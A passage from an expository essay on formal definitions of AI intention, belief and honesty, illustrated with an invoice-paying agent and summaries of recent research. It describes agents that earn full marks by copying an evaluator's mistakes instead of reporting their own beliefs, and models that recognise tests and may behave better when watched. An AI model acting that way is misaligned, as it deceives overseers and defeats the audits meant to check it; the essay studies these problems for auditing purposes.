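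The modal logics gave less stable answers. Cohen and Levesque's answer depended on whether the agent later changed its mind, and Rao and Georgeff's depended on whether the modeller included a future that the agent believed impossible. The causal definition also considers a situation that the agent doesn't expect, in which the budget is empty and no payment has been made, but it has a rule for constructing this situation from the diagram.

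Someone has to choose the variables in the diagram, and that choice can change what the agent counts as intending. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) shows this with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless an agent diverts it onto a side track, where it will hit one man. The side track loops back to the main track, so the trolley will stop only if it hits him. If the diagram has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him, whereas with a single variable for both, the agent intends his death.

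An auditor could make the same mistake with the invoice. If the diagram shows that emptying the budget is what pays the supplier, then emptying the budget lies on the path to the agent's utility, and the agent intends it. If the diagram has a separate variable for money leaving the account, with one arrow to the supplier and another to the budget, then the agent doesn't intend to empty the budget. The auditor can check which diagram is correct by topping up the budget during a payment. The supplier still gets the money even though the budget isn't empty, so the second diagram is correct.

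Separate variables don't solve every problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies because she values good grades and the job they will get her. Each is worth 10 points to her, and studying takes away 1 point. If we guarantee only the job, studying is worth 19 points and not studying is worth 10. If we guarantee the grades, the job follows, so studying is still worth 19 but not studying is worth 20. The grades alone are therefore the smallest sufficient set, and the student does not count as intending to get the job. The calculation is the same under Ward and colleagues' definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix the problem by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, but a modeller might think of adding it only if they already knew the right answer.

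The definition also covers only what lawyers call direct intent. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance doesn't intend the passengers' deaths in this sense, although a court may well treat the deaths as indirectly intended. An auditor who wants to hold the agent responsible for foreseen damage needs a second test.

### What the 2018 definition got wrong

Ward and colleagues built on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whose agent has a utility function and assigns probabilities to different causal models as well as to different settings, so it can be unsure what causes what. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the agent intends to affect a variable if some alternative action would be at least as good once its chosen action's effect on that variable, perhaps along with others, was guaranteed, and no smaller set of variables would be enough. The agent intends to bring about a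 particular value if it intends to affect the variable and that value is the best its action could produce.

The second step causes trouble when the best outcome depends on luck. Suppose that suppliers cancel one invoice in ten, and that the payment agent values a cancelled invoice at 12 points, a paid one at 10 and an unpaid one at 0. It can't make suppliers cancel, so it pays. The 2018 definition implies that it intends the supplier to cancel and does not intend the invoice to be paid, because cancellation is the best possible outcome. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intentionally pays the other nine invoices but doesn't intentionally cause the cancellation. They illustrate this criticism with a recommender system that gets its best result when a user falls asleep with the app running. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had seen part of the difficulty themselves, and thought "hopes" was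 often a better word than "intends" when an action has uncertain results.

Both definitions compare the agent's choice with alternatives that someone has to select. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Daniel funds a programme that supports five schools and four clinics instead of one that supports two schools and five clinics. He values each school and clinic at 1 point and subtracts 1 point for funding either programme. If the five schools would be supported whatever he chose, he could switch to the second programme and get 9 points instead of 8, so under the 2018 definition he intends to support only schools. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, he intends to support both schools and clinics. An auditor should therefore report which alternatives they used.

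Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that Cohen and Levesque's logic has no utilities and no way to express what would have happened otherwise. The causal definitions, however, barely cover commitment over time. Ward and colleagues consider a single decision, the choice of a policy, and treat the agent as committed to whatever that policy prescribes later. They don't specify when an agent should reconsider.

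### Inferring intention from behaviour

These definitions need the agent's own causal model and utilities, which nobody can read from a trained network. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, which replaces condition 2 with the requirement that the agent actually follows a different policy when we guarantee the outcomes in **Y**. The diagram in this version represents the world as it is and needs no utility variables.

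They prove that the two versions agree if the agent is robustly optimal and departs from the alternative only when this brings strictly higher utility. Fixing outcomes at the values that paying would give them doesn't change the utility of paying. If the agent now holds instead, holding must have become at least as good, so these outcomes were its reason for paying. The second condition settles ties in favor of holding. Without the bank fee, paying and holding are equally good once the supplier has the money, and an agent that paid anyway would wrongly seem to have had another purpose.

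The test for the payment agent is to settle the invoice by another route, make sure the agent knows, and see whether it still pays. If it does, settling the invoice was not a sufficient reason for the agent to pay. It may simply pay every approved invoice.

The guarantee must not change anything else that matters to the agent. If an auditor tells the agent that the budget is already empty, it will probably hold the invoice because it has no money to pay with. The auditor might then conclude that the agent had been paying in order to empty the budget. A better test is to tell the agent that on Friday evening the finance department will withdraw whatever remains. The budget will then be empty either way, but the agent can still pay on Friday morning.

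Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural definition to other researchers' results with CoinRun, a video game in which a character must avoid obstacles and collect a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its route. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the definition it intended to get the coin. A full check would have to consider every set of outcomes that includes the coin, which Ward and colleagues call infeasible in practice.

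They then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023:

| Situation | What they added | What GPT-4 did | Their conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user with a possible heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | an ambulance is already on the way | stopped urging the user to call for help and recommended aspirin | it had intended the user to get medical help |
| GPT-4 must get the user to say "banana" | the user has already said it | stopped hinting | it had intended this |
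| The same | the user says "apple" | went on hinting | it had not intended "apple" |
| The user will say "banana" only after "monkey" | the user says "monkey" | moved on to hints about "banana" | it had intended "monkey" as a means |

These are single conversations, so they don't show how often GPT-4 would respond this way. The "apple" case is a useful control because mentioning a fruit was not enough to stop the hints. Ward and colleagues counted a reply as different if its meaning had changed, and they acknowledge that small changes in wording can affect a language model's replies.

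The last example from Ward and colleagues shows what can go wrong when applying the definition. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, so by the definition it had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named C-4, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have known all along, and the explicit mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case the intention may have been real. The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive. Testing a conversation that named C-4 without claiming any knowledge of it would help to separate these two effects.

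*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notion of an agent to study belief and honesty. It also reveals a gap in the earlier paper. Ward and colleagues supported their use of the definition on GPT-4 with Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's theorem that an agent which adapts well enough to changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment. As Friedl and colleagues state it, this theorem covers only cases where the agent's decision doesn't affect any other variable that influences its utility. But an intended outcome has to be such a variable. Friedl and colleagues report that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have extended the theorem to some of the missing cases.

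### Honest answers and true answers

If we could rely on a trained agent's answers, asking it what it believes would be an easier way to find out. Friedl and colleagues call a variable observable for an agent if the agent has direct access to it when deciding, and latent otherwise, so the same variable can be observable for one party and latent for another. Neptune, for example, was latent for the astronomers who worked out its position from the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about variables that are latent for the people asking.

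In Friedl and colleagues' main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers have the same reports and can check answers about these measurements, but they have no measurement of sunshine. Sunshine affects the other readings, so the system may be able to infer it. The developers can't reward an answer according to whether the sun shone, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training utility.

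They represent the agent's beliefs as a second causal model with the same variables as the true one but possibly different arrows and probabilities. Two definitions follow, for an answer y to a question about a variable Y:

- The answer is truthful if Y = y in the real world.
- It is honest if no other value of Y is more probable than y in the agent's own model, given what the agent observes.

A payment agent that relies on an outdated log and wrongly answers that the goods arrived is honest but not truthful. If it thinks the log is wrong and still answers that they arrived, it is dishonest, even if they did arrive. Honesty here requires less than belief did in the earlier logics. For example, suppose an agent assigns three couriers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 of having made a delivery. It is honest if it names the first, although it thinks this answer is probably wrong.

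We explain an agent's behaviour partly by attributing to it a model of its own. In the weather example, the station's wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. A capable agent that is scored on the real wind and knows about the fault stops repeating the gauge's reading and infers the wind from the other measurements.

Friedl and colleagues use Richens and Everitt's theorem to show that honest and truthful policies are the same if the agent is capable enough and its observations always determine the answer. Their proof covers almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the probabilities and the decision affects only the utility. So developers might hope to get honesty by rewarding true answers.

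### Why correct feedback can't guarantee honesty

Developers can only reward what an evaluator judges to be true. The evaluator may be a person, a program or a log. An agent can earn the full reward by reporting its own best guess or by predicting the evaluator's verdict. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of agent an evaluation simulator. Both kinds give the same answers as long as the evaluator is right.

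For example, an agent reads supplier emails, photographs of the loading bay and the warehouse log, and must say whether the goods arrived. The developers mark its answers against the log, which was accurate throughout training.

| Case | Goods | Log | Honest agent's answer | Evaluation simulator's answer | Answer marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | arrived | received | yes | yes | yes |
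| Training | missing | not received | no | no | no |
| In use | missing | received | no | yes | yes |

Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about this. The first concerns evaluators that make learnable mistakes in training, meaning the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. Every agent that performs optimally in training is then dishonest, because repeating the mistakes earns a higher score. Mistakes the agent can't predict need not have this effect.

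The second theorem, the impossibility result, assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some in at least one situation outside it. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them. Under these assumptions, the training strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

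The proof compares two utility functions. One rewards the answer that is most probable given what the agent observes, and the other rewards agreement with the evaluator. In training, both always reward the same answers, so they have the same optimal policies. An agent that has a correct model of the world and optimally pursues agreement with the evaluator in every situation scores perfectly in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. When the evaluator is wrong, this agent repeats the mistake even though the right answer is most probable under its own model. The CoinRun agent's training was ambiguous in the same way, because reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward.

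The result depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. If both agents get full marks and training might produce either, the conclusion follows immediately. Friedl and colleagues summarise the result as covering feedback that depends only on behaviour, but such feedback does not by itself make training indifferent. A training algorithm changes a network's weights step by step from some starting point, and it may reach honest agents more often than simulators, or the reverse. The theorem shows that developers can't tell from full marks which agent they have, but it doesn't give a probability for either.

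The theorem also assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question is about the value of one of them. Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be if the agent had no variable corresponding to the question.

### Which audits does the theorem affect?

An audit is most open to error when it relies on a trained agent's own account of the facts. Even an agent with a good record on questions with known answers may not report its best guess about whether the goods had arrived when the auditor can't check. The question "What did you believe when you paid?" is strictly outside the theorem because it is about the agent's state, not a variable in its environment. But the auditor can't observe that state either, so the same doubt applies.

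More test cases help only if the two agents would answer them differently. An auditor could plant a false entry in the log, leave a photograph of the empty loading bay in the agent's inputs, and ask about the delivery. An agent that answers "yes" is either following the log or failing to understand the photograph, and a separate question about the photograph could distinguish these. If the developers then add such cases to the training and mark them correctly, the agent can no longer get full marks by copying the log, but it can still get them by predicting what this better evaluator would conclude. The theorem applies again if the better evaluator would be wrong in any situation.

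Other audits don't depend on the agent's honesty. An auditor can compare payments with the goods on the shelves, or read a belief base that a conventional program actually uses. In the behavioural test of intention, the auditor guarantees an outcome and watches what the agent does. But the auditor has to think of the right outcome and be able to guarantee it, as the researchers could when they moved the coin.

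### Would examining the internals help?

The theorem applies only to training strategies that are indifferent between an honest agent and a simulator, so it doesn't cover a strategy that can tell them apart by examining their internals. Friedl and colleagues suggest using methods that interpret a network's internals to provide feedback, but leave this to future work. Whether it would succeed depends on several further assumptions.

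The evaluation simulator in the proof has a correct model of the world. If a network of this kind represents the state of the goods internally, an auditor might be able to read that representation directly instead of asking the agent. Finding it would not show that the agent is honest, since an honest agent and a simulator could both represent the goods and the log. They would differ in which representation determines the answer. To find out which one does, the auditor would have to change each representation separately and see whether the answer changes, which is the method of intervention applied inside the network.

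The auditor must also identify the right representation. A common approach would be to train a second, simpler program to predict from the network's internals whether the goods arrived, using cases where the answer is known. But if the log was right in all those cases, a program that detects "the log lists the goods as received" fits them as well as one that detects "the goods arrived". This is the same ambiguity that affected the agent. If the developers also reward the agent according to the program's predictions, the program becomes another evaluator, and the agent might learn to satisfy it without being honest in cases where those predictions are wrong.

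The auditor can also use the planted log entries to check whether a reading is just a copy of the log. If the reading follows the photographs when the log is false, and does so again when the auditor changes only the photographs, it is not just a copy. It could still represent what a careful inspector would conclude from the photographs, rather than what the agent itself believes about the goods. To distinguish the two, the auditor needs a case in which the photographs mislead the inspector but the agent has other evidence of the truth. The auditor can construct such a case with a forged photograph, but not for a kind of error that the auditor hasn't thought of.

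## Do a language model's beliefs stay the same from one context to another?

An auditor who has found out what a payment agent believed about one invoice still needs to know whether the finding applies to the next. Modeling the agent with a single accessibility relation over the facts means assuming that it does, because the agent then considers the same worlds possible whenever it is at w2, where the manager approved the invoice and the goods are missing. An agent built on a language model can violate this assumption without any change to its weights, because two instances of it may have different contexts while the facts are the same.

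### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief can explain a language model's answers to many questions about the same case. They used 500 cases from each of three areas:

- a patient's profile, where the question is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease;
- part of a game of Werewolf, in which players have secret roles, where the question is whether a particular player is a werewolf;
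- a description of a social-science experiment, where the question is which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three ask how likely the event is, and one asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve ask for a decision under stated conditions, using four different thresholds and three wordings. These three, for example, should all lead to the same choice:

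| Wording | Example | Act if the probability is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | screen if the chance of disease is at least 20% | 20% |
| Costs | missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one | 20% |
| Bet | gain 4 points if the patient is ill, lose 1 point if not | 20% |

Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the language model's degree of belief. Its reported probabilities should vary around z. If p is the probability that it answers yes to a decision, then

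log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log(z / (1 − z)), with β > 0

They fit α and β separately for each prompt. Because β is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this, one number could encode any pattern of answers, and a good fit would mean little.

Smolin and Wilder then inferred z for new cases from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse. For the most capable language models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with half for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. They tested nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Giving each case a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

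For the best language models, predictions also stayed accurate for a wording or an area that was not used to fit the formula. The answer to one direct question about the probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. The weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another wording. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models may have a degree of belief but convert it into actions inconsistently.

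This is good evidence that a capable language model gives coherent answers to different questions about the same information. Each prompt repeated the case description, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when other material fills the context. It also doesn't settle whether z is a belief. A simple formula that calculated a patient's risk and compared it with a threshold would pass the same test. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs.

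### Instances that reason differently

A language model often writes out its reasoning before answering, and this text becomes part of its context. Because the software chooses each word partly at random, two instances given the same case can reason differently. Smolin and Wilder measured this effect with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. In each area, they took 30 cases and collected five pieces of reasoning per case from each model, without requiring the reasoning to end in a number. They then asked for the probability five times after each piece, for a total of 750 answers per model and area.

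About half of the variance between answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning the instance had in its context. If the answers about one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, differences in the reasoning would contribute a standard deviation of about 7 points, and so would differences between answers given after the same reasoning, since variances add and 7² + 7² is roughly 10².

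In a second experiment, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning per case and gave all 16 prompts after each one. They could often predict an instance's answers from those of another instance that had reasoned differently about the same case, but predictions from the instance's own answers were generally better, sometimes by a large margin. So the instances shared part of their belief because they had the same weights and the same case, and formed the rest while reasoning. Neither of the two language models was among the strongest in the study, and the proportions may differ for other models.

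An accessibility relation wouldn't show most of this variation. Suppose one instance gives the delivery a probability of 0.88 and another gives it 0.92. Both consider it possible that the goods arrived and possible that they didn't. But if the rule is to pay at 0.9 or above, the first holds the invoice and the second pays it, although both have the same information.

### After a debate or a long read

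Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied larger changes to the context. They asked a language model a question, gave it a task that added text to its context, and then asked the question again. They measured its stated belief by which of two opposing statements it supported, and its behaviour mainly by which tool it chose for a job. For example, a language model that supports veganism might be expected to choose a vegan restaurant.

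In two of the tasks, another language model tries to change the tested model's position, either in a debate or by using a set persuasion technique for ten rounds. These tasks used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raise safety concerns. In the other two tasks, the tested model reads a long text or does its own research, and it answers 51 political questions from surveys. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, with stated belief first and behaviour second. The persuasion column gives results for the technique of providing information.

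| Language model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
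| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

After a debate, GPT-5 changed more of its stated beliefs than of its tool choices, while Claude 4 Sonnet changed more of its tool choices. An auditor who only asked Claude 4 Sonnet for its opinion would have underestimated how much its actions had changed. In longer conversations, stated beliefs changed early and then settled, while behaviour kept changing.

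The 54.7% figure comes from questions about morality and about which requests to accept. GPT-5 could change its answers to these without changing what it took the facts to be, so the figure doesn't imply that it would change its mind about half of all deliveries. Some answers might also have changed if Geng and colleagues had asked the same question twice, as the variation between Smolin and Wilder's instances suggests, and the table has no baseline for this.

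These systems were also from 2025, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. Smolin and Wilder tested newer models but not long conversations, so their results can't show whether the shifts Geng and colleagues found have shrunk.

### Which changes does the evidence justify?

A payment agent should change its mind when the warehouse corrects the log. The theories of rational revision require this, and an agent that never changed its answers would be useless. A percentage of changed answers therefore needs to be broken down by what caused the change:

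| Text added to the context | Should the agent's belief in the delivery change? |
|---|---|
| the corrected warehouse log | yes |
| another agent's unsupported claim that the goods are missing | only as far as that agent has proved reliable |
| a user asking "are you sure?" for the third time | hardly |
| eighty pages on an unrelated subject | no |

When Geng and colleagues tested persuasion techniques on GPT-5, giving it relevant information changed 72.7% of its stated beliefs, appealing to empathy changed 65.7%, and citing the views of high-status people changed 64.4%. If only evidence had moved GPT-5, citing high-status people should have changed far fewer beliefs than giving relevant information did. The comparison is rough, because considering another person's perspective can be a good reason to change one's mind about a moral dilemma.

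Geng and colleagues also removed evidence from the texts that language models read. For each political topic, they blanked out the sentences closest to it in meaning. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading complete conservative texts, and still changed 90% when the 200 closest sentences were missing. The researchers conclude that a text's general framing causes the shift more than specific information does. But Grok 4 also changed 90% of its answers when it read only those 200 sentences, so for these texts either part was enough. The test used three conservative texts and ten topics. Its similarity measure can also miss sentences that matter to a topic without resembling it.

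*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) proposes a newer way to identify beliefs that a language model is likely to abandon. It tests a belief P against the other statements that the model either believes or has no settled view on. The stability of P is the fraction of these statements x for which the probability of P, given x, stays above the threshold for belief. If P stays above the threshold for 170 of 200 such statements, its stability is 0.85. A language model might believe "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France", but if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is less stable. A program estimates these probabilities from the network's internal activity as it processes sentences of the form "Given x, P".

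Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability and had a simulated user disagree three times. The 12 language models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. In 30 of 36 combinations of language model and subject, the less stable beliefs moved more on average. But the confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36, and in one the more stable beliefs clearly moved more. Stability is therefore a promising indicator but a weak one so far. High stability is also not always good, since a false belief that survives all counterevidence would be very stable. Dies and colleagues say that separating fragility from a proper response to evidence will require experiments that vary how relevant, reliable and strong the new information is.

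### Readings from inside the network

If a model's belief stays constant while its answers change, researchers might be able to find that belief in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers train simple programs called probes to read these numbers. Many probes are trained to find a direction in the space of activations along which true statements lie further than false ones.

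Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that such an internal representation should meet, each to a greater or lesser degree, before we call it a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where we expect the language model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it gives consistent results for rephrased, negated and combined statements.
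- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works for different subjects.
- Use: the language model relies on it to produce its output.

A probe can be accurate without tracking truth, because other properties can coincide with truth in the examples. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that were over 80% accurate on simple facts. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards apply to a language model at a single time. They leave open how its beliefs should relate over time, but they consider it reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation.

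There is conflicting evidence on uniformity. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that the directions for different tasks are mostly close to perpendicular, and that a probe works on a new task only when the two directions are similar. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements did better on a set of exam questions than probes trained on those questions. So a probe may work on a new subject, but an auditor has to check each time.

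Adding context also changes the direction that separates a language model's activations for true answers from those for false ones. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared this direction with and without a relevant passage in four small language models. The two directions were almost at right angles in the early layers and came closer together in the middle layers, but they never coincided. A passage that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the direction more than one that agreed with it.

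Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a probe's output can reverse from one context to another. Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, they first told the model that today was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of each real answer. Their probe then classified false answers as factual, which suggests that it had learned to detect the expected answer instead of the true one. They therefore trained a new probe on examples from both ordinary and opposite-day contexts.

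The new probe also reversed in some conversations. After the language model had spoken as a spiritual being with divine powers, the probe classified false answers on that topic as factual, while its readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's own answers changed similarly. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about the topic, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. Replaying a conversation written by another system had the same effect. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much smaller effect.

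Lampinen and colleagues think the language model was probably playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. But their main readings come from activations computed after the network was given an answer, so they can't show that the representation caused the answers, and the standard of use is still unmet.

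A flaw in the probe may also cause a reversed reading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that a probe trained only where a language model answers truthfully can't distinguish the truth from the answer the model is about to give. In deceptive contexts, where the two differ, the probe can fail even though the network still contains the truth. Training the probe on both truthful and deceptive contexts can recover the information. In the invoice example, this would mean including cases where the agent's answer is true and cases where it is false. Adding opposite-day examples did this for one kind of context, but the probe's readings were still reversed in others.

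### Believing that it is a test

Let u be the proposition "this is a test". Suppose the payment agent phones the warehouse whenever it believes u, and otherwise pays based on the log.

| Actual situation | If the agent believes u | If it does not believe u |
|---|---|---|
| Test | phones first | pays without phoning |
| Real invoice | phones first | pays without phoning |

An auditor can observe only the first row, but the harm comes from real invoices that the agent doesn't mistake for tests. The best evidence of how the agent handles those invoices is a test it doesn't recognise. If it recognises every test, it can pass them all and still pay for missing goods later, because the audit covered only the local states in which the agent believes u.

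The most detailed recent rates are in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the language model's abilities and risks. According to a digest of the card, *Evaluation Awareness*, an examination of its internals found signs that it was considering whether it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. The digest also breaks down individual turns of the conversations:

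| Signs that it suspected a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| none | 83.0% |
| unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| in the internals only | 6.5% |
| in the text only | 0.8% |
| in both | 0.3% |

An auditor who read only the text would have found suspicion in 1.1% of turns and missed the 6.5% where it showed only in the model's internals. The tests can still be useful with suspicion in 29% of transcripts, because an agent that misbehaved whenever it didn't suspect a test would probably have done so visibly in some of the other 71%. The tests are more likely to miss misbehavior if suspicion is more common, or if the agent misbehaves only when it is sure that nobody is testing it. These rates depend on methods of reading the internals, which may work less well in contexts unlike those used to develop them.

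There are fewer figures for later systems. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes "concerning hints" that the model can tell when it is being tested. It also reports that the model tends to consider what score a grader would give its answers, although this affected its behaviour only modestly. A commentary, *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, notes that the model mentioned being in a test more often than Mythos Preview did, although results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, showed the opposite. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings and should be read alongside the findings on test awareness.

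Researchers can also suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested and see what changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by inhibiting internal representations connected with being in a test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the finding that some forms of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic suggests that the model may be somewhat more willing to assist misuse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises a suspicious request. In that case, it would do the same in real use, and the intervention disabled a useful check.

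### Putting the context into the local state

The experiments rule out describing a language model by one fixed relation over the facts, but they don't rule out possible-worlds models in general, because an interpreted system can include the context in the agent's local state. Let f(c) be the set of worlds that an instance with context c considers possible, where the function f depends on the model's weights.

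Suppose two instances of the payment agent have the same weights and are handling the same invoice at w2. Both have the register entry in their contexts, but instance A also has the stale copy of the log, while instance B has the corrected log.

| Instance | Context | Actual world | f(c) | What it believes | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | register, stale copy | w2 | w1 | approved, goods arrived | pays |
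| B | register, corrected log | w2 | w2 | approved, goods missing | holds the invoice |

A single relation over the four worlds can't represent both instances, because it would have to lead from w2 only to w1 for A and only to w2 for B. A single relation can represent both if each state is a pair of a world and a context. The states accessible from (w, c) are the pairs (v, c) for every v in f(c), so (w2, stale) leads to (w1, stale), and (w2, corrected) leads to (w2, corrected). Like the earlier relation for the stale record, this relation satisfies KD45 as long as f(c) always contains at least one world.

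Suppose someone now adds the corrected log to A's context, next to the stale copy. The relation doesn't change, but A is in a new state because its context contains both documents. A language model that relies on the correction has f(c) = {w2}, and one that relies on the stale copy has f(c) = {w1}. The same construction covers the other experiments if we treat each piece of reasoning as a separate context, and likewise the conversation before and after a debate. To represent a model's suspicion that it is being tested, we add u to the propositions that are true or false in each world.

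### What the repair costs

The number of possible contexts grows so quickly with the number of documents that nobody can test them all. If each of 20 documents can be present or absent, there are 1,048,576 possible sets of documents. If all 20 are present but their order matters, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ contexts, not counting differences in wording.

The repair can also fit any behaviour. If f may assign a different set of worlds to every context, it can describe an agent that believes in the delivery whenever the number of words is even. This is the same objection that critics raise against dividing an agent's beliefs into fragments. To make predictions, we need rules that connect different contexts, such as this one:

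f(c + x) = f(c) if x is irrelevant to the invoice

An auditor can test the rule by adding irrelevant text to a sample of contexts and counting how often the agent's decision changes. Smolin and Wilder's results support a related rule for capable language models, since a single degree of belief predicted the answers to 16 different instructions. Geng and colleagues' results show that an auditor can't assume such a rule holds in long contexts. Where it fails, the auditor has to test the kinds of context the agent will work in.

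Under this relation, the agent also implicitly believes every fact about its own context, even a date on page 60 that had no effect on its answer.

### What the repair leaves out

An email may raise a question that the possible-worlds model can't express, such as whether the supplier still owned the goods when it sold them. Worlds w1 to w4 don't include that proposition. Adding it splits each of them in two, and the auditor has to work out f again over eight worlds. The context records that the email arrived but doesn't provide the new worlds, so somebody has to notice that the old ones are too coarse.

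Further training changes the weights and therefore f. We could add the weights to the local state, so that each version of the language model has its own states. This describes the change correctly but doesn't predict it. Evidence about f under the old weights applies to the new weights only if the two versions behave alike, which has to be tested again. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require beliefs to stay stable while the weights are changing, but an auditor who approved the old version still has to decide whether the approval covers the new one.

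Shared memory also makes it unclear what counts as the agent. Suppose A saves "goods arrived" in a store that B can read. Under the definition, B doesn't believe this until the software loads the note into its context. If A's session ends first, no instance believes it. Yet the company would say that its payment agent has a record that the goods arrived, and the next instance may pay because of that record. An interpreted system can represent the store and each time an instance reads it, but it doesn't determine whether the agent is each instance in turn or all the instances and the memory together.

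The same uncertainty affects a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder list several things that might have the belief: the language model itself, one instance of it, or something in between, such as the model while it presents a particular persona. In the argument about consciousness that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, the context grew with each turn, so the repair would describe one agent that changed its mind every time the speaker changed. The readings also fit a description of two characters with opposite beliefs that never changed.

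A network may also represent what a character accepts separately from what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) studied language models playing people from earlier times. A probe separated statements that people of the period believed from ones they thought false, using a direction almost at right angles to the direction for truth. This would allow a language model to speak for a character without adopting the character's beliefs. The paper cautions that its truth probes may detect how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the language model believes it.

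When an instance handles invoices, an auditor can tell whether it believes a claim or only made it in a role by checking how the claim affects its later actions. Suppose staff ask the instance to write a letter giving the supplier's side of a dispute, and the letter states that the goods arrived. If the instance later holds the payment because the goods are listed as missing in the log, the claim was part of the role. If it pays because of its own letter, it now believes the claim. If new instances that never saw the letter make the same mistake about similar deliveries, the auditor should look for the cause in the weights or in something their contexts share.

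## Where does the formal description of a running system come from?

To check whether a payment agent acted on a false belief, an auditor needs to know which worlds the agent considered possible. In the invoice example, a table gave this information. A company that runs such an agent has code, logs and emails, but usually nobody has written down the worlds or the accessibility relation. An engineer can write both by hand, a program can learn the relation from records, or a language model can translate documents into formulas.

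### What an engineer can supply
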